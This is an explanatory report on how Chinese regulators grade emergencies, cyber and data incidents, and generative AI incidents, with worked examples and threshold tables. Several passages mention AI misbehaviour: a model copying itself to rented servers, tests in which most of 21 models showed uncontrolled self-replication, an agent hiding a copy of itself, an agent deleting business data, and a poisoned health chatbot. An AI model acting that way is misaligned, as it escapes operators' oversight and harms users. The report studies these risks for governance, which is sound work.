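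As *L* grows, the probability needed to justify precautions falls. The damaged storage tank, for example, has a one in ten chance of killing 1,000 people. Under Order 493's top thresholds, one death is equivalent to about 3.3 million yuan of damage, a crude figure and probably too low, so *L* is 3.3 billion yuan. If emptying the tank and moving the neighbors out costs 10 million yuan, *C*/*L* is about 0.003. The precautions make sense at any probability above 0.3 percent, and the tank's 10 percent risk is more than 30 times that.

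Urgency affects the rule through *L*, which includes only the losses that people still have time to prevent. If the city waits until half an hour before the flood, closing the underpasses might prevent 30 million yuan of damage instead of 100 million. The probability needed to justify closing them then rises from 20 to 67 percent. If an official waits for a better forecast, the precautions may therefore no longer be worth taking by the time it arrives.

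The law contains the elements of this rule without stating it. Article 62 requires officials to assess how likely an event is and its possible effects. Article 10 addresses the burden of the measures themselves, which must be in proportion to the harm the event may cause. When officials have a choice of measures, they must pick the one that best protects people's rights with the least damage to others.

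The rule is least reliable when the loss is enormous and the probability tiny. A large enough imagined loss can justify almost any precaution, and it is hard to check whether a risk is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Rain forecasters can check their forecasts against a long record. *基于加密观测的重庆暴雨预警等级标准确定*, a study of warning thresholds for the municipality of Chongqing, used 5,363 local rainstorms from 2011 to 2021. Officials have no such record for a new kind of event, so *p* is closer to an expert's opinion.

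### False alarms and lost credibility

A city that follows the cost-loss rule will issue many false alarms. At a probability of 0.3 percent, the event does not happen 997 times out of 1,000. False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. People who have left home several times for no reason may stay put the next time, and companies may start treating red as routine.

The rule can include this cost. If each false alarm does future damage worth *F*, precautions make sense when *p* is above (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*). In the underpass example, an *F* of 20 million yuan raises the threshold from 20 to 33 percent. For the storage tank, even an *F* of 50 million yuan raises it only from 0.3 to about 1.8 percent. Protecting credibility can therefore be a good reason to withhold a warning about moderate damage, but it is a much weaker reason when thousands of lives may be at stake.

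Weather agencies take false alarms seriously. In April 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency announced new criteria for its five-level warning system. It would issue a Level 3 landslide warning only when it expected conditions to reach the Level 4 threshold. The agency said this would cause far fewer false alarms than the old heavy rain warnings. It also excluded from its Level 4 heavy rain warnings any places where nobody would need to evacuate, such as those outside expected flood zones. Narrowing the area this way reduces false alarms without delaying warnings to people in danger.

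China's four colors offer another way to limit the damage, because officials can respond to a low color with cheap measures that are easy to reverse. For example, the Chongqing researchers estimated how often each county would issue each color under their proposed thresholds, and how often a rain disaster would follow. The last column shows the number of warnings multiplied by the share not followed by a disaster.

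| Warning color | Warnings per county per year | Chance of a disaster | Warnings per county per year with no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 5.4 | 30% | 3.8 |
| Yellow | 4.0 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Orange | 1.3 | 85% | 0.2 |
| Red | 0.18 | 95% | 0.01 |

Most blue warnings would be false alarms, but they would cost little if they mainly led to closer monitoring. A county would issue a red warning only about once every five and a half years, and almost all of them would be justified, so people would have good reason to obey them. If the possible loss were 100 million yuan in both cases, the cost-loss rule would support spending up to 30 million yuan on precautions under a blue warning and up to 95 million under a red one.

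Waiting for a red warning would still be a mistake, because it would leave a county unprepared for nearly all the disasters that follow a warning. By the same estimates, only about 3 percent of those disasters would come after a red warning, while about three quarters would come after a blue or yellow one, though many of these would probably be small.

Graded measures also have drawbacks. Officials can reopen a school the next morning, but students have still missed a day of class. The reply to the false-alarm objection works best for standby teams, extra monitoring and brief closures, and less well for measures that cannot be undone.

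### Five red warnings in Zhengzhou

A well-chosen color is of little use if nobody acts on it. The State Council's investigators found that Zhengzhou's weather bureau issued five red rainstorm warnings before and during the flood of July 2021, the first at 21:59 on July 19 and the fifth at 16:01 on July 20. The city did not start its Level I response until 16:30 on July 20, more than 18 hours after the first red warning. *2021 年中國河南省鄭州洪災探討* (林, 許 and colleagues, 2021) reports that 201.9 mm of rain fell between 16:00 and 17:00 that day, an hourly record for any Chinese weather station.

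The red warnings did not automatically raise the response level. The flood headquarters needed city leaders' approval to go to Level I. According to Zhengzhou Daily, it based both increases that day on the heavy rain already under way, rising rivers and overfull reservoirs, and in the afternoon it also cited flooded streets. These were all signs that the emergency had already arrived, while the first red warning had been issued the night before.

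Officials can close this gap by tying precautions directly to the warning color. In Guangdong, a red rainstorm signal closes schools without a separate decision. Zhengzhou took a similar approach in August 2025. *China's Zhengzhou Issues Red Rainstorm Warning, Hikes Emergency Flood Response Status* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) reports that a red warning required a citywide shutdown, while the flood response rose only from Level IV to Level III. The drawback is that a mistaken red warning now shuts down a city of more than 12 million people, so the forecasters who choose the color have much more responsibility than they did in 2021.

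## Grading cyber and data incidents by people affected, hours and records

Cyber incidents rarely kill anyone, so a scale based on deaths would put nearly all of them in the lowest grade. Chinese regulators kept the four severity grades but based them on how long a system is down, how many people lose service, how many records leak and how much money is lost. The main thresholds are in an annex to the national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents (the cyber reporting measures). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on November 1.

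Electricity officials had already graded harm other than casualties. State Council Order 599 of 2011 grades power accidents by how badly they disturb the grid or cut supply. Under a standard that covers Zhongwei, a city in the Ningxia region, a blackout is major if the city's grid loses 60 percent of its load or 70 percent of its customers lose power.

The cyber reporting measures define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or their data and business applications, and negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The CAC explained in *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a published question-and-answer session, that the cause can be an attack, a software defect or a human error. An AI system that wiped its operator's database by mistake could therefore count. A model that had copied itself to rented servers and done nothing else might not, because it would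 not yet have harmed a network or its data.

### The thresholds in the 2025 annex

The table gives the main numerical criteria, which *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) sets out in English. Incidents that fall below all of them are normally graded "general".

| Measure | Especially major | Major | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
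| Its main functions stop | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Government website unreachable | 24 hours (provincial or higher) | 6 hours (prefecture-level city or higher) | 2 hours (prefecture-level city or higher) |
| Share of population affected | 50% of a province | 50% of a prefecture-level city | 30% of a prefecture-level city |
| People who lose essential services | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
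| People whose personal information leaks | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Views of illegal or harmful content on a hacked site | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 100 million | 20 million | 5 million |

Critical infrastructure here means "critical information infrastructure," the networks and computer systems in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure could seriously harm the country. The three loss thresholds match those in the 2014 environmental plan.

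As with workplace accidents, meeting one criterion is enough to place an incident in a grade, and the highest grade it reaches applies. Under the draft annex of December 2023, an incident is major if it meets one of the conditions for major and does not reach especially major.

The criteria do not include deaths or injuries. If an attack shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, officials using the annex would look at how long the systems were down and how many people lost medical care. They could consider the deaths only under a general clause on other serious threats.

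### What changed from the draft

The CAC published the draft for comment on December 8, 2023, and kept most of its top-grade thresholds in the final version. The thresholds it kept include a 6-hour outage of critical infrastructure, 10 million people without services, 100 million people's data and a loss of 100 million yuan. It changed seven other figures.

| Measure | Grade | 2023 draft | Final text |
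|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | Major | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | Large | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Its main functions stop | Major | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Its main functions stop | Large | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Share of population affected | Especially major | 30% of a province | 50% of a province |
| Share of population affected | Major | 30% of a city | 50% of a city |
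| Share of population affected | Large | 10% of a city | 30% of a city |

Infrastructure outages now reach the middle grades sooner than under the draft, while the population shares are harder to meet. Some guides have mixed up the two versions. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), written for Japanese companies, gives the draft's infrastructure thresholds for a large incident, 30 minutes and 2 hours. Huld's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* and Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) both give 10 and 30 minutes, as Yang does.

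The higher population shares make no difference in most provinces, because the absolute numbers still apply. Most provinces have more than 20 million people, so an incident that cuts people off from essential services there reaches the top grade at 10 million people, before it reaches the 50 percent share. The share matters only in provinces with fewer than 20 million people, such as Qinghai, which has fewer than 10 million.

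The regulator also widened the draft's list of essential services, which covered water, electricity, gas, oil, heating and transport. The final text adds medical care and shopping, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, so a long failure of a big shopping app can now count as a disruption of essential services. Global Times' *China releases document for soliciting opinions on management of cybersecurity incident reporting* (2023) highlighted the theft of national security information as a severe incident under the draft, but the final measures leave incidents involving state secrets to separate rules.

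### How the target, the loss and the social harm combine

The CAC modeled the annex on GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard for classifying and grading cybersecurity incidents. Its predecessor, GB/Z 20986—2007, came out in June 2007, two months before the legislature passed the Emergency Response Law. An incident's grade depends on the impact on the affected target, the business loss and the social harm, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*.

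An incident's grade depends on both the importance of the target and the size of the loss, so a more important system reaches a given grade with less disruption. A six-hour outage is especially major if it stops critical infrastructure entirely, and major if it makes a provincial government's website unreachable. An ordinary company's website has no time threshold, so the same outage there is graded only by how many customers lose a service or how much money is lost.

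An official can give a high grade to an incident that meets none of the numerical criteria. The draft annex lists three general conditions for each of the top three grades, and any one is enough: damage to an important system, the loss or theft of sensitive data, or some other threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. The numerical criteria come after these conditions and describe incidents that "normally" (通常情况下) belong in that grade.

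Because a grade depends heavily on the target, it means little outside its own standard. China University of Mining and Technology uses the same four grades for its campus network, and it grades a fault as especially major if everyone on campus is offline for more than 36 hours. Under the national annex, the same fault would probably be graded general.

### Who must report, and how fast

Operators must report any incident graded large or above, and the deadline depends on the type of operator.

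| Operator | Reports to | Deadline | Next step for major and especially major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | Its sector's regulator and the police | 1 hour | Regulator tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central government body | Its department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | Office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| Any other operator | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | Office tells the CAC within 1 hour |

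News of a major incident should therefore reach the CAC within an hour and a half, three hours or five hours, depending on the operator, compared with up to seven hours for a workplace accident. Most companies, presumably including most AI developers, now have four hours to report, rather than the one hour the draft gave all operators.

The reporting deadline is counted from when the operator discovers or learns of the incident, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*. Huld's table counts from when the incident occurred, but CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English version of the articles, supports Bird & Bird. The difference matters most for leaks, because a company that discovers a theft six months later could not meet a deadline counted from the theft.

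Companies probably don't need to report general incidents. CMS, JETRO and Zhong Lun read the measures this way. Yang agrees that this seems to be the intention, but notes that the measures don't explicitly exempt these incidents and suggests that cautious companies report them anyway.

An outage of critical infrastructure can change grade while its operator is still writing the first report. Suppose a subway's control system fails completely at 14:00 and staff notice at once. The incident becomes large at 14:10, major at 15:00 and especially major at 20:00. The one-hour reporting deadline also falls at 15:00. The operator is supposed to report the expected development and further harm, and engineers may know by 14:15 that the repair will take eight hours, but the thresholds apply only to the hours that have already passed.

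### A leak at an online shop

Suppose an online retailer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, discovers at 09:00 on a Monday that intruders copied its customer database overnight. The intruders also took the shop offline for five hours. The company is not critical infrastructure. By noon, the retailer has the following figures.

| Measure | Result | Grade on this measure |
|---|---|---|
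| Personal information leaked | 12 million people | Major |
| Direct economic loss | 8 million yuan | Large |
| Customers unable to shop | 90,000 | General |
| Website offline | 5 hours | No threshold for an ordinary company |

The leaked data makes the incident major. The retailer has until 13:00 to tell Zhejiang's cyberspace office, and because a crime seems likely, it must also promptly call the police. If the office receives the report at 13:00, it has until 14:00 to inform the CAC.

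The first report must state what happened, when and where, what grade the retailer has assigned, what harm has resulted and what the retailer has done about it. The official form allows another 72 hours after the first report to give the cause and likely development, which here means until 13:00 on Thursday. Within 30 days of finishing its response, the retailer must send a full account of the causes, the harm, who was responsible and what it has fixed.

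If the company removes duplicate records on Tuesday and finds that only 9 million people were affected, the incident's grade drops to "large". The report was still necessary, but the provincial office would not have had to alert Beijing within the hour.

The retailer does the initial grading itself, so it has a reason to undercount. If it claimed 900,000 victims, the leak would fall below the reporting threshold of 1 million. But the 8 million yuan loss would still make the incident "large", so the retailer would have to understate both figures to avoid reporting it.

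The government uses penalties and leniency to counter this temptation. Under the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, a company that neglects its security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are serious, and responsible staff up to 1 million, according to JETRO. Article 11 of the measures offers lighter penalties, or none, to operators that took reasonable precautions, followed their emergency plan, reduced the harm and reported on time. Outsiders can also report an incident through a hotline, a website or the messaging app WeChat.

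Few companies will have to calculate an incident's grade. JETRO considers a large incident unlikely at Japanese firms in China because most of them hold too little data.

### The industry ministry's scale for data incidents

Industrial, telecom and radio companies have a second scale, in an annex to the industry ministry's 2024 data security plan, which also contains the warning colors described earlier.

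| Measure | Especially major | Major | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 1 billion | 100 million | 50 million |
| People whose personal information is involved | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| People whose sensitive personal information is involved | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Telecom networks or systems interrupted or seriously disrupted | 24 hours | 12 hours | 8 hours |

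The two scales have the same thresholds for ordinary personal information but different ones for financial losses. A loss of 100 million yuan is especially major under the cyber reporting measures but major under the ministry's plan. The plan also gives sensitive information, such as medical records or location histories, ten times the weight of ordinary information. If the 12 million stolen records had been location histories from a telecom company, the leak would have been especially major on the ministry's scale and major on the CAC's. The company would have to report under both, because industry-specific duties apply in addition to the general ones.

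The ministry's reporting deadlines are tighter. A company must immediately report any incident graded large or higher to the local industry regulator. If the regulator judges the incident major or especially major, it must telephone the ministry's data security office within 10 minutes and follow up in writing within 30 minutes.

As in the environmental plan, the response level matches the grade. At Level IV, the company itself manages the incident and decides when the response ends. An AI incident with no measurable harm would start at this level unless someone used a clause on possible harm.

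The plan's last criterion for each grade covers other incidents that "cause or may cause" (造成或可能造成) harm of that severity. If someone stole the control settings of a chemical plant, for example, officials could grade the theft by the explosion it might lead to. The theft would first have to count as an incident, which the plan defines as the misuse, damage or exposure of data that has caused harm to national security, the public interest or someone's legal rights. It arguably would.

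Officials may overlook the "may cause" clause. The plan ends with a flow chart of the criteria for each grade and response level, in which the ministry included the hours, losses and record counts but left out this clause and the criterion on threats to national security. Someone grading an incident in a hurry from the chart alone would see criteria only for harm that has already happened.

The grading standard for data incidents at banks and insurers relies much less on numbers. Any leak of core data, the most tightly protected class in China's data rules, is especially major. A serious threat to several institutions can be major if it *may* interrupt their business. A leak can be large if it does people harm that they cannot undo, or can undo only at high cost, so the standard partly covers irreversibility. Relying less on numbers gives officials more room to act early, but two officials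 could easily grade the same incident differently.

### How far "threat" reaches

These scales are more useful for AI events than the accident thresholds are, because they count interruption and exposure as harm in themselves. The retailer's leak is major as soon as the data gets out, whether or not anyone ever uses it for fraud. The record count therefore measures an exposure that has already happened, although most of the harm it could lead to has not.

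Like the accident thresholds, nearly all the other thresholds measure what has already happened, including the one for spread. Suppose hackers post a false emergency notice on one of the country's largest platforms. The operator discovers it at 10,000 views, enough for a large incident, and the views double every hour. The notice passes 100,000 views after about 3 hours and 20 minutes and becomes a major incident. It has 160,000 views at the four-hour deadline, and less than three hours later it passes 1 million and becomes especially major. Officials can act sooner, because provincial cyberspace offices and police may declare that content has spread widely before it reaches a threshold.

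The word "threat" gives them similar discretion elsewhere, but its limits are unclear. The draft annex ends each list with other incidents that "pose an especially serious threat, cause an especially serious impact" (构成特别严重威胁、造成特别严重影响), or the equivalent for a lower grade. The Chinese joins the two phrases with a list comma, which can mean "and" or "or". If it means "and", a threat alone does not meet this criterion. The ministry avoids this ambiguity by writing "cause or may cause".

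The criteria on important data offer a firmer basis for grading danger. Chinese regulators class data as important if its leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. They do this before any incident, so they have already made much of the judgment about how dangerous a theft would be. Mayer Brown reads the measures as grading any leak of important data at least large and any leak of core data at least major. Zhong Lun's wording is narrower, since the leak must also pose a "relatively serious threat" to national security and social stability.

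Regulators could use the same approach for AI. If they classed the weights of the most capable models as core data, then on Mayer Brown's reading the theft of those weights would immediately be a major incident, regardless of the number of victims or the size of the loss. Officials would only have to establish which file was taken. The classification would not help them grade incidents involving a model whose developer had published the weights, or one that did something dangerous without its weights being stolen.

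## The four levels for generative AI services

In September 2025, the secretariat of TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued an emergency response guide for companies that offer chatbots, image generators and other generative AI services. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the guide to September 15, and the committee released it a week later. The guide's four levels match the four severity grades.

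TC260 had published a draft of the guide in December 2024 and allowed two weeks for comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. In April 2025, between the draft and the final version, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the guide as the country's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI.

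### Three incident types or ten

English summaries of the guide give different numbers of incident types. Concordia AI lists three (content security, data security and cyberattacks), while MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues count ten. The ten categories come from GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard on which the cyber thresholds are also modeled. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the guide covers content, data and cyberattack incidents "among others" under section 5.1 of that standard. Ten is therefore the full count, and the three are the types that TC260 singled out for generative AI.

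Content incidents involve information that the national AI standards define as harmful or illegal. One of those standards, GB/T 45654-2025, covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and unfair commercial practices. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in the data a model uses. Cyberattacks include tampering with the model itself and flooding a service with traffic until it stops working.

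TC260 also classified the sharing of hacking or data theft techniques by an AI system as a content incident. A chatbot that insults an ethnic group and one that explains how to break into a power company's network therefore fall under the same type, so the severity level has to distinguish them.

### What decides the level

Providers rate an incident's severity from level 1 to level 4 based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss, and the social harm. These levels rank the incident, so they are separate from the response levels I to IV in government plans. The table combines Concordia AI's examples with the reporting rule in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, a technology-regulation database entry on the final guide.

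| Level | Severity grade | Example | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security | Immediate |
| 2 | Major | Mass leakage of sensitive personal data | Immediate |
| 3 | Large | None given | Immediate |
| 4 | General | None given | Routine |

The December 2024 draft had a broader top level. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) gives the example of an incident in which manipulated models or harmful content disrupt public safety.

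None of these summaries gives numerical thresholds or a formula for combining the three dimensions. The examples suggest that a severe result in one dimension is enough to set the level, as under the maximum rule for accidents. Misinformation can reach Level 1 even if the chatbot's provider loses no money, and a leak can reach Level 2 before anyone misuses the data. But a provider could also weigh the dimensions together and might then arrive at a lower level.

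Suppose a small company's free chatbot invents a report of a dam failure, and thousands of people flee their homes. Using the same scores as in the accident formula, the company might rate the importance of the service as 1, the business loss as 1 and the social harm as 3. The incident is major if graded by its highest score, but the average is 1.7, between general and large, and a company that rounded it down would not have to report the incident immediately.

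A provider that relied on the Level 2 example alone would also put a leak of 100 million people's personal information one grade too low. Under the cyber reporting measures, such a leak is especially major.

Because the examples use the word "threatens", misinformation can reach the top level for what it might do to national security, even if there are no victims. But it must already be "large-scale", so someone has to see it spread before it qualifies.

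If an AI system shares hacking techniques, that counts as an incident even if nobody has used them, which improves on the accident rules. But if one user has received working attack code and has not yet run it, the business loss and social harm are both zero so far. The incident will probably be graded Level 4, the lowest level, unless the provider counts the harm the code could do.

### A poisoned health chatbot

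One of the draft's case studies concerns an AI system that gave misleading medical information. To show how the procedure works, suppose a company runs a health chatbot that looks up answers in an online medical library. An intruder plants false pages in the library, and the chatbot starts to recommend ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller.

TC260 advises providers to prepare before an incident happens by setting up a response team, writing a plan for each type and level of incident, and holding training and drills. It also advises them to keep libraries of risky keywords and of test questions, and to update the test questions regularly.

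TC260 also recommends real-time monitoring of system traffic and of a model's inputs, outputs and parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior). At 10:00, an unusual number of answers about high doses triggers an automatic alert. In the guide, "early warning" means this kind of alarm inside one company. The summaries don't include any warning colors or warnings to the public.

By 10:20, the response team assessing the incident knows that 6,000 people have seen the false advice and has heard of no injuries. The incident fits all three main types, because an outsider broke in, altered data and caused harmful output. Health advice is an important service, but the company has lost almost nothing. The team might choose Level 4 if it counts only the social harm so far, but Level 3 or higher is more reasonable if it considers what could happen when people follow the advice.

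Suppose the team chooses Level 3. It activates the matching plan, blocks all answers about drugs and immediately reports to the regulator. It then investigates, finds the planted pages and removes them. If the model had also been trained on those pages, the company might have to retrain it. The team tests the chatbot with questions about doses before restoring the service.

Afterwards, the company reviews how the intruder got in and how well the team performed. It adds the painkiller question to its test library and revises its plan, manuals and next drill.

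The cyber reporting measures would give a different result, because the incident falls below all their numerical thresholds. Unless officials used a general clause on threats, it would be classed as a general incident, and the company probably wouldn't have to report it. The immediate report under Level 3 would therefore be based only on the guide.

### Which parts are binding

Following the guide is voluntary. TC260's practice guides are "standards-related technical documents" that publicize cybersecurity standards and offer practical guidance, according to the preface to *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide in the same series. The industry ministry's plan for data incidents uses much stronger language, stating that emergency work must comply with the plan (应当遵守).

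Some summaries make the guide sound legally binding. Concordia AI writes that it requires companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, and Digital Policy Alert files it under "cybersecurity regulation". A company that ignored the guide's reporting rule would break the law only if it also had a legal duty to report, for example under the cyber reporting measures.

TC260 wrote the guide to help companies carry out the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding rules that the CAC issued in 2023. The measures require providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The revised Cybersecurity Law also has an article on AI, but Concordia AI finds no new binding duties for developers in it.

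Advice can still have legal consequences. During 2026, police inspected AI models and services that companies had registered with the authorities. In a notice carried by National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau warned that internal rules are worthless in an inspection if a company cannot prove it has followed them, and that police may even treat them as evidence of poor management. The bureau was writing about company rules in general, but a provider that copied the guide's emergency plan and never held a drill would be taking this risk.

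### Training, internal use and downloadable models

TC260 wrote the guide for companies that provide generative AI services and for the government departments that handle incidents, so it leaves out much of what happens before a model reaches the public. The Interim Measures also cover only public-facing services. According to Concordia AI's summary of a *Science* article by Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, China's AI rules focus on service providers and exempt scientific research and the open release of models.

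A provider could probably still grade some events during training. If intruders stole or altered the training data for its next model, the incident would fit the data security type, and the importance of the data would determine its level. The same would apply to the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

Dangerous behavior by the model itself is much harder to assign to one of the four levels. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. The scenarios included a surge in demand on the system and an agent losing the computing resources it ran on. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency toward what the researchers call uncontrolled self-replication.

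Suppose a company saw the same behavior while testing a model internally. The event would involve no attack, leak or harmful message to a user. It might fit one of the seven categories that the summaries do not name, but the company would then have to grade an event that affected no service and caused no business loss or social harm. All three dimensions point to Level 4, if the event gets a level at all.

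Concordia AI's assessment supports this reading. It finds only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide, and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The headline of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) goes further, but it is too narrow, since leaks and model tampering have little to do with content. The article also mentions that the document covers cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues more accurately write that China's current AI rules mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes.

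Downloadable models pose a different problem, because the guide's main containment measures, suspending the service and retraining the model, don't affect copies that people have already downloaded. If the developer published the weights on purpose, the release also can't be graded as a leak.

Under the police bureau's notice, a company that offers an AI application to the public is a service provider and must complete its own registration and security assessment, even if the developer of the underlying model has already registered that model. Every service therefore has a responsible company, but a problem shared across services is divided into many small incidents.

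Suppose 500 companies build services on the same downloadable model, and a flaw in it exposes 2,000 users of each service to dangerous advice. Each company sees a minor incident, chooses Level 4 and files a routine report. Across all the services, the flaw has reached a million people. Only someone who combined the 500 reports would see the total, and routine reports may arrive too slowly for anyone to do so in time.

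The spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gave regulators a real case of this kind. Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted it quickly in early 2026. The national computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its users and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance advised organizations to monitor it in real time and shut down any risk as soon as they found it. Zhang and colleagues mention no severity level in their account, but the authorities acted on a description of the harm the agent could do, without waiting to measure actual losses.

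### When the provider grades itself

The provider's own response team assesses the incident, so the company that may be at fault determines how soon the regulator hears about it. An online shop that wanted a lower grade under the cyber reporting measures would have to misstate a number, but an AI provider may only have to describe the social harm as limited. That is a matter of opinion, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that the company had lied.

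An immediate report could lead to an order to suspend the service, so the provider is at least as tempted as the shop to choose a low grade. Even an honest team may underestimate the danger, especially in the first hour, when it is busy with the technical fault and has heard from few users.

Some providers may not have the records they need to choose a level. The police bureau concluded from its 2026 inspections that most companies still focused their safeguards on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over how people use a model's output and where data goes. Such a company can count the harmful answers its filter caught, but it may not know what users did with the ones that got through.

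Regulators could reduce the problem by reviewing the grade a provider chooses and changing it, since TC260 wrote the guide for government departments as well as companies. They could also require companies to keep the records behind each grading decision. The bureau already wants providers to keep end-to-end traces of data so inspectors can reconstruct where the data came from and what it was for.

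Lawmakers elsewhere have made reporting depend less on a severity grade. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a large developer to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The developer still has to judge the risk, but the duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

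### What graver cases could use

Despite these gaps, Concordia AI argues that the guide's procedures will build capacity that companies and officials could later apply to more serious risks. A provider that follows the guide will have a trained team, a working alarm, a way to suspend its service and a regulator's contact details, all of which it would need if its model began to help users make a pathogen.

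Much of this would also help with rare disasters. The switch a company uses to stop false medical advice can also stop dangerous biology answers. A team that has reported ten leaks will save time on the next incident because it already knows whom to call. By starting with common incidents, TC260 gives companies many more chances to practice than rare disasters would.

The argument is weaker for skills that companies do not practice. A team cannot use lists of forbidden keywords to judge whether a model has given a novice real help with a weapon, or whether an agent has hidden a copy of itself. It would need specialists and different tests. Grading by visible harm could even slow a team down, because the team would be used to treating incidents without victims as routine.

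Drills would show how much of this capacity exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, has criteria for emergency response that include an emergency plan covering AI, coordination between agencies, exercises held since 2024 that use AI scenarios, and reviews after incidents. Publishing the guide helps meet the first criterion. The others depend on what companies and agencies have done since.

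### Related work in 2026

TC260's AI documents from 2026 cover related subjects and do not change the guide's four levels. In July, the committee released a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications, according to China Briefing. The guide's levels apply to incidents instead. In August, TC260 published a practice guide for individual users of AI services, which USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes as advice on safe use and the limits of AI answers.

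The closest follow-up to TC260's guide is an international proposal for guidelines on the same subject, managing security incidents in generative AI services. China's industry ministry and a Chinese telecom equipment group submitted *Proposal to initiate a new work item X.sim-gai* (2025) to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, in November 2025. By August 2026, the project had produced ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026). Xinhua reported in November 2026 that a separate Chinese-led proposal for an international standard covers responses to risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning.

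TC260 has addressed loss of control in a separate document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, and that humans may not be able to foresee or control where this leads.

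## Chinese plans that grade danger before there are victims

An AI system that escapes its operators' control may leave no casualties or losses to count for weeks. Chinese planners have long faced the same problem with epidemics, earthquakes and nuclear plants. In all three fields, officials can assign a high severity grade or activate a high response level before they have a death toll.

### A few cases of a new disease

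The National Public Health Emergency Plan, issued in February 2006, has seven criteria for an especially major event, none of which sets a minimum number of deaths. *Grading of public health emergencies*, from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), lists the criteria in English and again uses "major" for the third grade.

| What happens | Condition for the top grade |
|---|---|
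| Pneumonic plague or pulmonary anthrax | In a large or medium-sized city, or in two or more provinces, with a trend of further spreading |
| SARS, or bird flu in humans | Cases occur, with a trend of further spreading |
| A group illness with an unknown cause | Several provinces, with a trend of further spreading |
| A disease that is new, new to China, or previously eliminated there | A new disease occurs or arrives, with a trend of further spreading, or an eliminated one circulates again |
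| A dangerous pathogen | It goes missing |
| A severe epidemic in a country that borders China or has transport links with it | Imported cases seriously endanger public health security |

The seventh criterion lets the national health authority put any other event in the top grade.

Two or three cases of SARS can therefore be enough if the disease seems likely to spread. The plan does not define a "trend of further spreading" (扩散趋势), but epidemiologists can measure spread by the average number of people each patient infects. If an outbreak starts with five patients and each patient infects an average of 2.5 people, the fifth round of infections will have almost 490 cases. If the average is 0.8, that round will have fewer than two. Unlike a count of deaths, a grade that considers likely spread can distinguish these outbreaks while each still has only five patients.

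The criterion for new diseases does not depend on how dangerous the disease is. Read literally, it would make a new virus that causes a mild cold an "especially major" event as soon as the virus began to spread. The drafters seem to have accepted some false alarms because doctors cannot know how deadly a new disease is until many patients have recovered or died.

An illness with no known cause must spread more widely to receive a high grade. The health authorities' trial scheme for group illnesses of unknown cause applies when three or more people in one place develop the same symptoms, usually within two weeks. Some of them must also become severely ill or die, and experts must be unable to explain the illness. Such a cluster is graded major if it affects several counties or cities in one province, and especially major if it affects at least two provinces and is spreading. Provincial and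 national health authorities can also assign these grades at their discretion.

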